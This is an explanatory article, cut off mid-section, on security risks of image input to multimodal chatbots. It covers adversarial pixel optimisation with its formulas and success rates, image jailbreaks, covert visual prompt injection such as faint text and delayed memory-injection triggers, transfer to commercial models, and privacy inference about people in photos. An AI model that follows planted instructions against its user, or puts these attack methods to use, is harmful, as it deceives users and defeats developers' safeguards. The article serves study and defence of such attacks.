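# Security risks of image input in multimodal chatbots: adversarial images, visual prompt injection and privacy exposure

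## How a chatbot takes in a picture, and who can abuse it

A multimodal chatbot accepts pictures as well as typed text. It is built on a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. People upload photographs of menus, letters, charts, rashes and broken boilers and ask questions about them. OpenAI made picture input broadly available for its GPT-4 model in September 2023, and the current models from OpenAI and Anthropic accept pictures.

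Picture input creates several security problems, all of which get called "image attacks". Somebody can steer the model's answer by changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, which produces an adversarial image. A user can put a request in a picture that the model would refuse if it were typed. A stranger can write instructions into a picture and leave it where another person's chatbot will come across it. And a user can ask about someone in a photograph without that person's consent. A fix for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, training a model not to name strangers will not stop it from following instructions written in a picture.

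### From upload to answer

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, an open model that is a good example because its design is simple and public. When a user uploads a JPEG, software first decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. It then resizes the grid to the size the model expects, here 336 by 336 pixels. The model therefore receives a different picture from the one on the user's screen, and attackers can use that difference. The resized grid contains 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 numbers.

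The next component is the vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model can process. It works on small square patches rather than single pixels. LLaVA-1.5 uses an encoder called CLIP ViT-L/14 (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024), where 14 is the side of a patch in pixels. Since 336 / 14 = 24, a 336 × 336 pixel picture becomes a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 of the original numbers. The encoder produces one vector per patch, in reading order from top left to bottom right. It also combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch containing half a letter can reflect the other half too.

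These vectors do not yet fit the language model, which works on tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token by a vector of its own format. A small network called the projection does the conversion. In the original LLaVA, the subject of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projection was a single learned matrix:

H = W · Z

Z stands for the encoder's output, W for the matrix, and H for the resulting vectors, which have the same number of dimensions as word vectors. Liu and colleagues replaced W with a two-layer network. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how developers train such a projection. They freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projection on captioned pictures, until the language model can reconstruct the caption from the converted vectors. For LLaVA-1.5, the developers used 558,000 picture-caption pairs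 in this step, then another 665,000 examples to train the model to follow instructions about pictures. The whole training took about a day on eight graphics processors. Other designs have more complex connectors, some of which condense the patches into fewer vectors.

In the last step, software joins the picture's vectors and the typed question's vectors end to end in one sequence. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) writes this as S = [PE(x_i); PE(x_t)], where x_i are the image tokens, x_t are the text tokens, and PE adds a code for each token's position. In a commercial chatbot, the sequence usually also contains the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The language model then generates its answer one token at a time, basing each token on everything before it.

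Commercial systems use different patch sizes. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for its Claude models, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels, so the same 336-pixel picture becomes 12 × 12 = 144 visual tokens. OpenAI's current documentation gives 32 by 32 for GPT-6 Astra. The picture then takes 11 × 11 = 121 patches, with the last row and column extending past its edge, and OpenAI applies a multiplier of 1.2 and bills 146 tokens. Both companies shrink large pictures. OpenAI's "high" setting reduces a 2048 by 2048 picture to 1600 by 1600, and Anthropic reduces a 3840 by 2160 screenshot to 2576 by 1449 for its newer models and 1456 by 819 for older ones. Neither guide describes the design of the encoder, so LLaVA illustrates the principle but may differ in detail from Claude or GPT-6.

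According to the same documentation, neither company's models process a file's metadata, such as the coordinates a phone may store with a photograph. If a model works out where someone took a picture, it does so from the pixels or from what the user typed.

### Why the model can read a sign

Older software reads text in pictures with optical character recognition (OCR), a separate program that finds letters and outputs them as characters. A VLM doesn't need a separate program. Its encoder processes letters as patterns in patches, like everything else in a picture, and the model learns to read them from many training pictures that contain writing, paired with text that repeats or uses it. Liu and colleagues, for example, added two such datasets, OCRVQA and TextCaps.

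To find where a model reads text in images, researchers study attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how strongly each earlier position in the sequence feeds into the next token. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, rendered long texts as series of 2 to 12 images, hid a number or a sentence in them and asked open models to find it. Some heads attended most strongly to exactly the patches that held the answer. Switching off the 20 highest-scoring of these heads in Qwen2-VL-7B lowered the model's score on questions about scanned documents from 76.3 to 59.7, while switching off 20 random heads left it at 75.1.

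Baek and colleagues concluded that these heads are distinct from the ones that copy typed text. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, came to nearly the opposite view. They had a smaller model of the same family, Qwen2-VL-2B, transcribe text, tables and formulas from pictures. They ranked its heads by how well each head's attention tracked the writing, and again by how well each copied from typed text. The two top-20 lists shared 13 heads for text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. Disabling the top 20 copying heads raised the error in transcribing text from 0.11 to 0.62 (0 is perfect). Disabling the top 20 heads for reading text in pictures cut the model's recall on the typed-text task from 0.91 to 0.36.

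The two papers disagree partly because they measure overlap differently. Baek and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number in either group, and found 0.35 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.13 for InternVL2-8B. By that measure, 13 shared heads out of 20 is 0.48, so the papers' results for the Qwen models are closer than their wording suggests. Baek and colleagues also found that switching off the copying heads of Qwen2-VL-7B lowered its document score to 67.1, which is hard to reconcile with full separation. Huangfu and colleagues, however, saw the link weaken in the newer Qwen3-VL-2B. Disabling its heads for running text barely reduced typed-text recall (from 1.00 to 0.97), although the heads for tables and formulas still mattered a great deal. The two kinds of reading probably share more machinery in some models than in others.

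Both teams found that the reading happens inside the language model, in the same computation that handles the user's question. For security, this shared finding matters more than their disagreement, because no separate program passes the model the image's text labelled "found in image". *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) also finds, in four VLMs, that the attention heads responsible for reading can be used to put pictures without any text into words.

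### Why nothing marks the text as data

A chatbot can treat a sentence in a photograph as content to describe or as an instruction to follow. Ordinary software is, or should be, designed to keep data and instructions separate. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for the two. It compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name. SQL injection has a good remedy, which is to send the command and the user's entry separately so that the database never interprets the entry as a command, but a language model receives instructions and data in one sequence.

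Developers can't simply treat everything in a picture as data, even though the system can identify which vectors came from the encoder, because users often give instructions through pictures. A student photographs a worksheet and types "do number 3". Someone uploads a handwritten to-do list and asks the chatbot to draft the emails on it. In both cases, the user wants the model to follow instructions written in the picture. Whether the model should follow a written instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user meant, and the pixels record neither. Developers can train a model to give writing in pictures less weight and put markers around untrusted input, but these measures rely on learned behavior, and an attacker can search for an input that makes it fail.

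### Three kinds of attacker, three kinds of victim

A man asks a chatbot for a forged doctor's note, and it declines. He then writes the request on paper and uploads a photo of it. This is an attempted jailbreak, an input a user gives a model to get it to do what its safety training forbids. The attacker is the user, and his target is the developer's restrictions. If the attempt works, it harms someone outside the conversation, in this case his employer.

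Suppose a woman uploads a screenshot of a shop page and asks which of four kettles to buy. One seller has used small, pale text in its product photo to tell AI assistants to recommend its kettle. If the chatbot complies, the woman, who has broken no rule, is the victim of a visual prompt injection, in which a third party places an instruction in a picture and the model follows it against or beyond the user's request. NIST calls this an indirect prompt injection and notes that the primary user is often the one harmed.

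A jailbreak gives users what they want over the developer's objections, while an injection gives them something they did not ask for. The injected answer may contain nothing objectionable. "Buy this kettle" would pass any filter for harmful content, because the only thing wrong with it is that an attacker prompted it.

In the remaining situation, the model may work exactly as its makers intended, with no hidden text, altered pixels or broken safeguards. A passenger photographs a stranger on a train and asks the chatbot where she probably works, or which suburb is behind her. The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but the victim is the person in the photograph, who takes no part in the conversation and may never hear of it. One form of this privacy harm is attribute inference, the deduction of a fact about a person, such as income or health, that the photograph does not show directly.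 NIST's taxonomy uses the same term for extracting a sensitive attribute from a model's training data, and its term "privacy compromise" likewise concerns information held inside an AI system, so neither definition covers the woman on the train.

Some cases are hard to classify as either a jailbreak or an injection. Suppose a job applicant hides faint instructions in a scanned CV and uploads it to an employer's screening chatbot. This is better described as an injection, because the chatbot serves the recruiter and the hidden text overrides the recruiter's request, although it resembles a jailbreak in that the applicant submits the file himself. The literature uses these terms loosely. NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when the main user supplies the offending instructions, and notes that a third party's injection may use jailbreak techniques.

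The hard case for privacy arose in practice when OpenAI tested GPT-4's vision feature before release with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people and people with low vision. The test began with nearly 200 users in March 2023 and had grown to 16,000 by September, with an average of 25,000 requests for descriptions a day. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces of people they met and people in social media posts, which sighted people can see for themselves. The request resembles the train passenger's but differs in purpose, which a model can hardly check. OpenAI compromised by working towards letting the tool describe people without naming them, and left open whether visually impaired users should get special treatment.

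Adversarial images are a technique that anyone can use, so they do not make a fourth situation. A user can optimise a picture's pixels to break the model's restrictions, or a third party can do the same to make another person's chatbot give a false answer.

### What the attacker has, and what counts as success

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Each step from pixel values to answer is arithmetic, so the attacker can use the weights to compute gradients, which show how a slight change to each of the 338,688 numbers in the LLaVA example would shift the probability of a chosen answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between.

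Anyone can download an open-weight model such as LLaVA and mount a white-box attack on it, with full access to its weights. The makers of closed commercial models don't release their weights, but an attack built on one model can also work on another, which is called transfer. NIST therefore regards open-weight models as a feasible route to attacking closed ones, though the work it cites concerns text strings, and whether image attacks transfer needs separate evidence.

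The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, which researchers calculate in different ways. Some count the share of single attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Others count the share of test cases in which at least one of a stated number of attempts succeeds, which can give a far higher figure for the same attack. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two published rates are comparable only if they are based on the same number of attempts, the same test cases and the same rule for judging success.

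Developers often publish the refusal rate instead of the attack success rate. OpenAI reported in its GPT-4V system card that, after additional training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in an internal evaluation. That means an attack success rate of at most 2.8% on prompts chosen in advance, with no retries after a refusal.

### The risks OpenAI named in 2023

That card, dated 25 September 2023, records what a leading developer worried about when it first released picture input widely. In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what it did about the problems it found. OpenAI had run its own evaluations and asked outside experts to probe the model.

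Many of the problems they found involve no attacker, but are reliability failures that harm users who trust the model's answers. The model merged neighbouring labels in a scientific diagram into terms that do not exist. It could confuse left and right in medical scans, where the patient's right side appears on the left of the image, and OpenAI judged it unfit for any medical function. When shown two state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first.

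Other entries concern misuse by users. OpenAI tested screenshots of known text jailbreaks and "image synonyms", in which, for example, a picture of a knife replaces the word "kill". It also considered whether the model could solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The outside experts got the model to praise lesser-known hate groups by showing it their symbols, and examined how it could write disinformation to accompany an image. As one safeguard against forbidden requests in pictures, OpenAI ran uploads through a conventional text scanner. The card uses "adversarial images" here to mean pictures with text laid over them, not pictures whose pixels an attacker has optimised.

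A good part of the card also concerns the people in photographs. OpenAI tested whether the model would identify them, guess their age or race, or work out the city from the background. It was also concerned about "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions that the picture cannot support, such as which of two people is more dangerous.

The card's text doesn't mention a third party, like the kettle seller, who plants instructions in a picture to turn the chatbot against its own user, although the model it describes could already read a menu aloud. By March 2025, NIST was treating indirect prompt injection as a separate class of attack, with subsections for attacks on availability, integrity and privacy.

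## Adversarial images: small pixel changes that steer the answer

An adversarial image is a picture whose pixels an attacker has changed by optimisation so that a model gives an output the attacker chose. The attacker may want a wrong description, such as a dog called a cat, or a specific sentence, such as an advertisement that appears whatever the user asks. The attacker may also want the model to carry out requests its safety training taught it to refuse. Researchers have achieved all three on open models, but some need much larger pixel changes than others.

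### Finding the change

The attacker starts with a photograph x, with its pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a target output y. He looks for δ, a list of small changes, one for each value. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of every change. A budget of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. The task is then to

minimise L(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

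The loss L measures how far the model is from the target. For a target text it is

L(x + δ) = −log p(y | x + δ, q)

where q is the user's question and p is the probability that the model answers with y. A lower loss means a more probable target. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it.

The usual method is projected gradient descent. In each round, the attacker runs the model on the current picture and computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value. He moves every value a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss, then pulls back any value that has left the budget. In symbols:

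x′ ← Π( x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′)) )

Here x′ is the current altered picture, α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient, and Π pulls values back into the allowed range. One attack in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) used steps of 0.5/255 and at most 500 rounds. At that step size, a value can reach the limit of an 8/255 budget in 16 rounds. The later rounds mostly revise which values go up and which go down. Finally, software rounds the values to whole numbers so the result can be saved as an ordinary image file.

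### Why tiny changes add up

A 3% change in one pixel value has almost no effect on the chatbot's answer. The attack works because the attacker can make hundreds of thousands of these changes, all shifting the answer in the same direction.

Take the 338,688 values that LLaVA-1.5 receives and a budget of 8/255, and suppose that the gradient has an average size of 0.0001 per value. In the linear approximation, each change contributes its own size times its gradient. One value moved by the full budget shifts the loss by about three millionths. If every value moves in the direction that lowers the loss, the total is

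338,688 × 0.0001 × 8/255 ≈ 1.06

The loss is a negative logarithm, so a fall of 1.06 makes the target about e^1.06 ≈ 2.9 times as probable.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by the same amount. Roughly half of the changes raise the loss and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 582:

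582 × 0.0001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.002

That changes the target's probability by about 0.2%. A model can therefore handle random noise well and still fail against an attack of the same size.

Tripling a probability is often not enough. For a sentence with a starting probability of one in a million to become near certain, the loss must fall by almost 14. The linear figure only approximates the first step, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. Repeated rounds can reduce the loss much further.

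### Why pixels are easier to search than words

An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the gradient predicts fairly well how the model's output will change. In text, the attacker can replace "cat" with "car" but can't make 1% of that change, so he has to test whole substitutions.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4, an open model in which a picture takes up the space of 32 text tokens. They pursued the same objective once with a picture and once with 32 freely chosen tokens. The text search took about 12 times the computation and still reduced the loss less than a picture whose pixels could each change by at most 16/255 of the full range. The attacker also has far more pictures than texts to choose from. They counted about 10^362,507 possible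 pictures and at most 10^128 texts of that length. They cautioned that no theorem guarantees the advantage of images and that better text searches might narrow it.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) reports that two existing text attacks got Vicuna, a safety-trained language model, to produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2, an older model, that they knew from brute-force search had a solution. The better attack solved 11% of them. They concluded that the text attacks were too weak to test robustness, and conjectured that stronger ones would succeed.

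*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarial images with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, then the leading text attack. Images with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255 of its range broke refusals in 92% of cases, against 82% for the text attack. The gap was much wider when the attacker needed the model to output an exact sentence, which the images achieved 99% of the time and the text attack only 13.5%.

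### A chosen sentence

Carlini and colleagues asked for a toxic phrase at the start of the reply. They began from random noise instead of a photograph and set no practical limit on ε. The attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. The changes turned out small anyway. Measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, the average was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. (The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the rest, but these figures give a ratio of about three to five.)

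A third party who plants a picture doesn't know what the victim will ask. Bailey and colleagues therefore optimised each picture over 52,000 instructions, so that the model would reply to any of them with the same sentence. They tested the pictures on 1,000 instructions not used in the optimisation and counted only exact matches. The target was a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. A second attack tried to make the model write an email command containing the user's text, which would leak the conversation if the chatbot could send email. They also tried to get past the model's refusals and to make it claim falsely that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

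| What Bailey and colleagues aimed for | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chosen sentence | 0% | 94% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Leak of the user's text | 0% | 80% | 73% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Broken refusal | 8% | 76% | 92% | 92% | 90% | 64% |
| Consistent false fact | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 85% |

The false fact was much harder to induce than the fixed sentence. For the attack to succeed, the model had to answer 20 different questions as though the tower had moved, for example by naming the Tiber as the river beside it. Because no single target sentence covers all those answers, Bailey and colleagues adjusted the image so that the model's output probabilities matched those produced by a typed instruction to believe the false fact. In their abstract, they claim success rates above 80% for all the attack types and call the required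 perturbations small, but the false-fact attack passed 80% only when they removed the limit on ε.

The attacker may also control only part of what the model receives, such as one advertisement on a web page. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels, 7% of the picture, produced the attacker's chosen sentence 95% of the time when it stayed in one place. When its position varied, the patch had to cover about half the picture to reach a similar rate.

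A chatbot that gives the same odd sentence in reply to every question soon arouses suspicion. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, dealt with this by making the sentence wait for a topic. A picture uploaded at the start of a conversation normally stays in the model's input for every later turn, so it can still influence an answer long after the user has forgotten it. They optimised the picture for two outputs at once:

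log p(normal answer | first question, x + δ) + log p(chosen sentence | conversation so far, trigger question, x + δ)

The first term keeps the model helpful when the user asks about the picture, and the second makes it produce the attacker's sentence when the user asks a trigger question, such as which stock to buy. The optimisation also varied the number of conversation turns before the trigger, up to eight, so that the effect would not depend on when the trigger came.

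The tests used ε = 8/255 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, with two sets of 20 pictures. The target sentences recommended a phone, a car that does not exist, a party called the National Freedom Party or GameStop shares. An attempt counted as a success only if the recommendation appeared on cue and nothing related to it had appeared in earlier turns. For every model and every target, some attempts succeeded, even after more than 25 unrelated turns. The models often invented reasons for the recommendation, such as the safety features of the nonexistent car. Some results were less convincing. Qwen3-VL once recommended an Apple iMac as a new car and then explained that an iMac is a desktop computer. An older attack that optimised only a single question and answer failed almost completely beyond the first turn.

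An attacker wouldn't need a high average success rate because, as Schlarmann and Hein point out, he can test many pictures on his own copy of the model and post only the ones that work. The method requires the weights of a base model, but pictures made using Qwen3-VL also worked on two models that other developers had adapted from it.

### A broken refusal

An attacker can break a refusal by optimising the image to force only the opening of the answer, so that the model starts by agreeing. Carlini and colleagues found that once a reply begins with harmful text, the model tends to continue with similar text. Bailey and colleagues used this approach for the broken refusals in their table, and checked by hand whether the model had made a reasonable effort to fulfil each of 100 harmful requests. With an unaltered photograph, the rate was 4%. They suspect that removing the limit on ε lowered the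 rate for altered images to 64% because the model learned to give the agreeable opening and then failed to answer the question.

Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general, and searched for an image that made a model likely to produce them. They did not optimise the image for agreement with requests. They then showed it to MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful requests, took ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand. With pixel changes limited to ε = 16/255, compliance with requests about violence and crime rose from 50.1% to 80.0%, although none of the 66 sentences gave instructions for a crime. Compliance rose from 26.2% to 61.5% for requests for attacks on particular groups, and from 48.9% to 58.9% for requests for disinformation.

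MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the violent requests even when the picture was an ordinary photo of a panda, so the attack weakened a safeguard that already failed often. Qi and colleagues also tested LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat, which had gone through more thorough safety training. On a benchmark of prompts that invite toxic continuations, the strongest picture raised the share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%. That is a large effect, but the benchmark does not test whether a model will explain how to commit a crime.

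*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) describes a single synthetic image optimised to make models begin their answers with an agreeable phrase. The highest reported success rate for any one model on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests, was 93%.

When the user is the attacker, the image can be an obvious fake, even a square of coloured noise, because it doesn't have to fool anyone. Tests that allow only small pixel changes show how sensitive a model is, but a user attempting a jailbreak doesn't have to keep the changes small.

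### A wrong description

To change what a picture appears to contain, an attacker can work on the vision encoder and leave the language model out of the optimisation. He picks a second picture as the target and minimises

L = D( v(x + δ), v(x_target) )

where v gives the encoder's output and D measures the distance between two outputs. If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for an altered tank as for an ambulance, the language model has little to go on except the ambulance. In *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023), researchers had already used access to the encoder alone to break the safety training of several models. The approach suits an attacker because developers often build on public encoders such as CLIP, which he can download even if he doesn't have the rest of the model.

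Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the image encoder of four open models. The encoder made up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters, so each round took much less computation. They paired 1,000 photographs with random targets, ran 50 rounds, and had a separate language model judge the resulting descriptions. At ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, the description matched the target in 41% of cases for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. The success rates were far higher, at least 93% for all four models, when any description unlike the original counted.

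The low figures for Qwen and Phi could mean that those models are robust or that the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues found the same ambiguity with text. For the Qwen family, a weak attack looks like the better explanation. Zhang and colleagues reached 33% on the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a pixel-change limit of only 4/255, by a stricter test. They aligned the vectors after the projection, as the language model receives them, and matched them position by position, so that the top left of the altered picture resembled the top left of the target. They also ran the attack for 500 rounds. The rates aren't directly comparable because the two experiments used different model sizes and picture pairs, but a smaller pixel-change limit would normally make the task harder.

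The main results are for Qwen3-VL, tested on 469 pairs of photographs. To pass, the model had to name the target as the main object, confirm that it was present, and deny that the original object was there. It did all three for 8.7% of pairs at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 64.4% at 8/255. It confirmed the target much more often, for 35.0% of pairs at 2/255 and 80.6% at 4/255. In many of the failures, therefore, the model reported both objects. Some successes also kept details of the original photograph. In one, the model described a tabby cat instead of a dog, but the cat was lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's photograph.

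Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same result by optimising the picture so that the model would name the target when asked for the main object. The strict success rate stayed at about 24% even when they raised the limit on pixel changes from 4/255 to 16/255. The model often gave the target's name in answer to that question but described the original object when asked for a description. Forcing a chosen answer therefore does not necessarily change what the model reports about the rest of the scene.

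On video, the position-by-position attack passed the strict test for 35.9% of 128 pairs at 1/255, where each value can change by only one step. The reason for the gap between video and photographs is unclear. The earlier arithmetic offers a possible explanation, since a video has many more values to change, but sampling more frames, which raised the number of visual tokens fivefold, barely changed the success rate at 2/255. The video clips also came from a different dataset than the photographs.

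Tests with these small budgets show how sensitive the models are under ideal conditions for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures without compression loss, at the resolution the model uses, and did not test whether the effect survives resizing or recompression. They used one language model as the judge and did not check its judgements against human ones. Their optimisation did not converge within 500 rounds on LLaVA-1.5, the older model, so they reported no rate for it.

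## Do adversarial images work on models the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker can't compute gradients for a closed chatbot, so he has to optimise his image on a model he can download, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. If images transfer this way, the high success rates on LLaVA and Qwen suggest that closed commercial products may also be vulnerable. If they don't, those rates matter mainly to companies that build products on open models.

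An attacker can also send the target test pictures and learn from its answers. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) present a pure-transfer attack, which probes an open model and never queries the commercial target, and a query-assisted attack, which uses the target's answers to find the regions of a picture where changes mislead it most. A user attempting a jailbreak can use either. Someone who posts a picture for strangers' chatbots to find may not know which model will read it, and so relies on transfer.

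Researchers had reason to expect adversarial images to transfer from one model to another. Images built to fool one image classifier often fool others, and strings of text optimised on open language models had made GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard answer requests they would normally refuse.

### A large search that mostly failed

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this expectation on more than 40 open models. They trained 18 of these themselves, combining different vision encoders with language models such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. They looked for a single picture x that would make one or more models comply with many harmful requests, by minimising

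L(x) = − Σₘ Σₙ log pₘ(yₙ | qₙ, x)

where m runs over the attacked models and n over pairs of a harmful request qₙ and a compliant answer yₙ. The pictures did not have to resemble a photograph. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then scored whether the answers were harmful and also useful to someone with bad intentions, so gibberish did not count.

In one study, researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image succeeded against the model it was made to attack in fewer than 500 rounds, but it did not work on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The researchers then optimised images against groups of eight models. These images succeeded against all eight in about as many rounds as a single model had taken, but still failed on every model outside the group.

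Adversarial images transferred only between closely related models. In one experiment, four models started from the same encoder, language model and connector (the network between the two), and three of them received additional training data. A picture built on the fourth raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the fourth model itself. In another experiment, the target was the attacked model itself after further training. With the picture, its harmfulness score was 87.5% after one pass through the training data but only about 40% after three, when the score without an attack was about 30%.

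Images built to attack eight closely related models at once scored near the maximum on the target model. The exception was a target whose developers trained the connector before the language model. Images built on models in which the two were trained together never worked on it, even though it started from the same components.

An attacker rarely has eight models closely related to a closed commercial one. But they may well have one closely related to a product adapted from an open model, and Schlarmann and Hein's images did work on two adaptations of Qwen3-VL. Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that transferable image jailbreaks exist. They had too little computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and wrote that a different optimisation might have changed the result.

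### Later claims of success

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, suspected that earlier adversarial images exploited quirks of the surrogate model. Their attack, UltraBreak, randomly rotates, rescales and shifts the image in every round and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so the image's effect can't depend on exact pixel values in exact places. UltraBreak also rewards output close in meaning to the target answer, whereas older attacks aim for one exact sequence of tokens.

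A single synthetic picture, built on Qwen2-VL-7B with no requirement that it look like a photograph, also raised the average success rate of harmful requests on five other open models. The rate rose from 6% without an attack to 52% on AdvBench, a standard set of requests, and from 41% to 71% on SafeBench. A language model judged whether the answers fulfilled the requests.

Part of this gain came from the typed prompt, which also told the model how to begin its answer. On AdvBench, the average rate across four of the models was 25% with the prompt alone and 58% with the prompt and the picture. Adding the picture raised the rate only from 91% to 93% for LLaVA-1.6, but from 0.4% to 36% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

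The effect on commercial models was smaller. On a milder set of requests, the rate rose from 26% to 39% for GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% for Claude 3 Haiku. These are all among their makers' smaller models. The rate rose only from 24% to 26% for GPT-5, and it fell from 30% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cui and colleagues suspect that their surrogate was too small. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved when the surrogate was larger or the target smaller, but they lacked the resources to test a surrogate close to GPT-5 in size.

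*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that images built on Qwen-VL at ε = 32/255 jailbroke larger commercial models. Averaged over four sets of requests, the success rates were 17.0% for GPT-4o, 29.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rate for Gemini ranged from 11.4% to 58.7% depending on the set. The paper compares these results with those of a rival attack, which averaged between 5.9% and 11.6%, but not with those for an unaltered image. The missing comparison matters because Cui and colleagues recorded rates of 24% and 30% without any attack.

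A third party usually wants the chatbot to produce a particular sentence rather than to get past a refusal. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) pursue this goal in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* with an attack called CoTTA. It prints the chosen sentence very faintly across the middle of a photograph, then adjusts the pixels until three public vision encoders produce similar vectors for the photograph and for a plain picture of the sentence. The faint text and the pixel changes together stay within 16/255.

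Ding and colleagues tested CoTTA on 100 photographs that the model was asked to caption. The attack tried to make the model give a short recommendation instead, such as a suggestion to search for a conference. They counted a success when a language model rated the output's similarity to the chosen sentence above 0.3 on a scale up to 1. By this measure, CoTTA succeeded on GPT-4o in 74% of cases. In a larger test with 1,000 photographs, it succeeded in 65% of cases on GPT-4o, 54% on GPT-5 and 73% on Gemini 2.5. Removing the faint text lowered the GPT-4o rate in the smaller test from 74% to 54%, so CoTTA is partly an adversarial image and partly a written instruction that people are unlikely to notice.

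Most image attacks change what the model sees while it continues to do what the user asked. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make the model treat the user's unchanged question as a different request. Their attack, CrossMPI, targets the vectors inside the language model at the point where picture and question have begun to mix. They found that point by training a small classifier on the vectors of each layer and looking for layers that respond to a change of task but not to a change of wording alone. In a version of MiniGPT-4, these were layers 13 to 15, near the middle of the network. CrossMPI also limits how much each pixel can change, allowing larger changes near the part of the picture that matters most to the answer and smaller ones farther away.

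Yang and colleagues optimise the pictures on publicly available models and count a success when the target model carries out the attacker's task. They report a success rate of 66.36% in the black-box setting, 49.09 percentage points above the average of four earlier attacks. This rate is for the setting as a whole, not for any one commercial chatbot. It also assumes that the attacker knows the user's exact question in advance. A seller might guess what shoppers will ask about a picture of a kettle, but for most uploaded pictures the attacker probably couldn't predict the exact question.

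### The September 2026 re-test

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial images can make current models carry out a specific harmful task. They attacked three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three open ones (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B). Each model received 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question about its contents. The attacker could change only the image, so the injected task always competed with the user's question.

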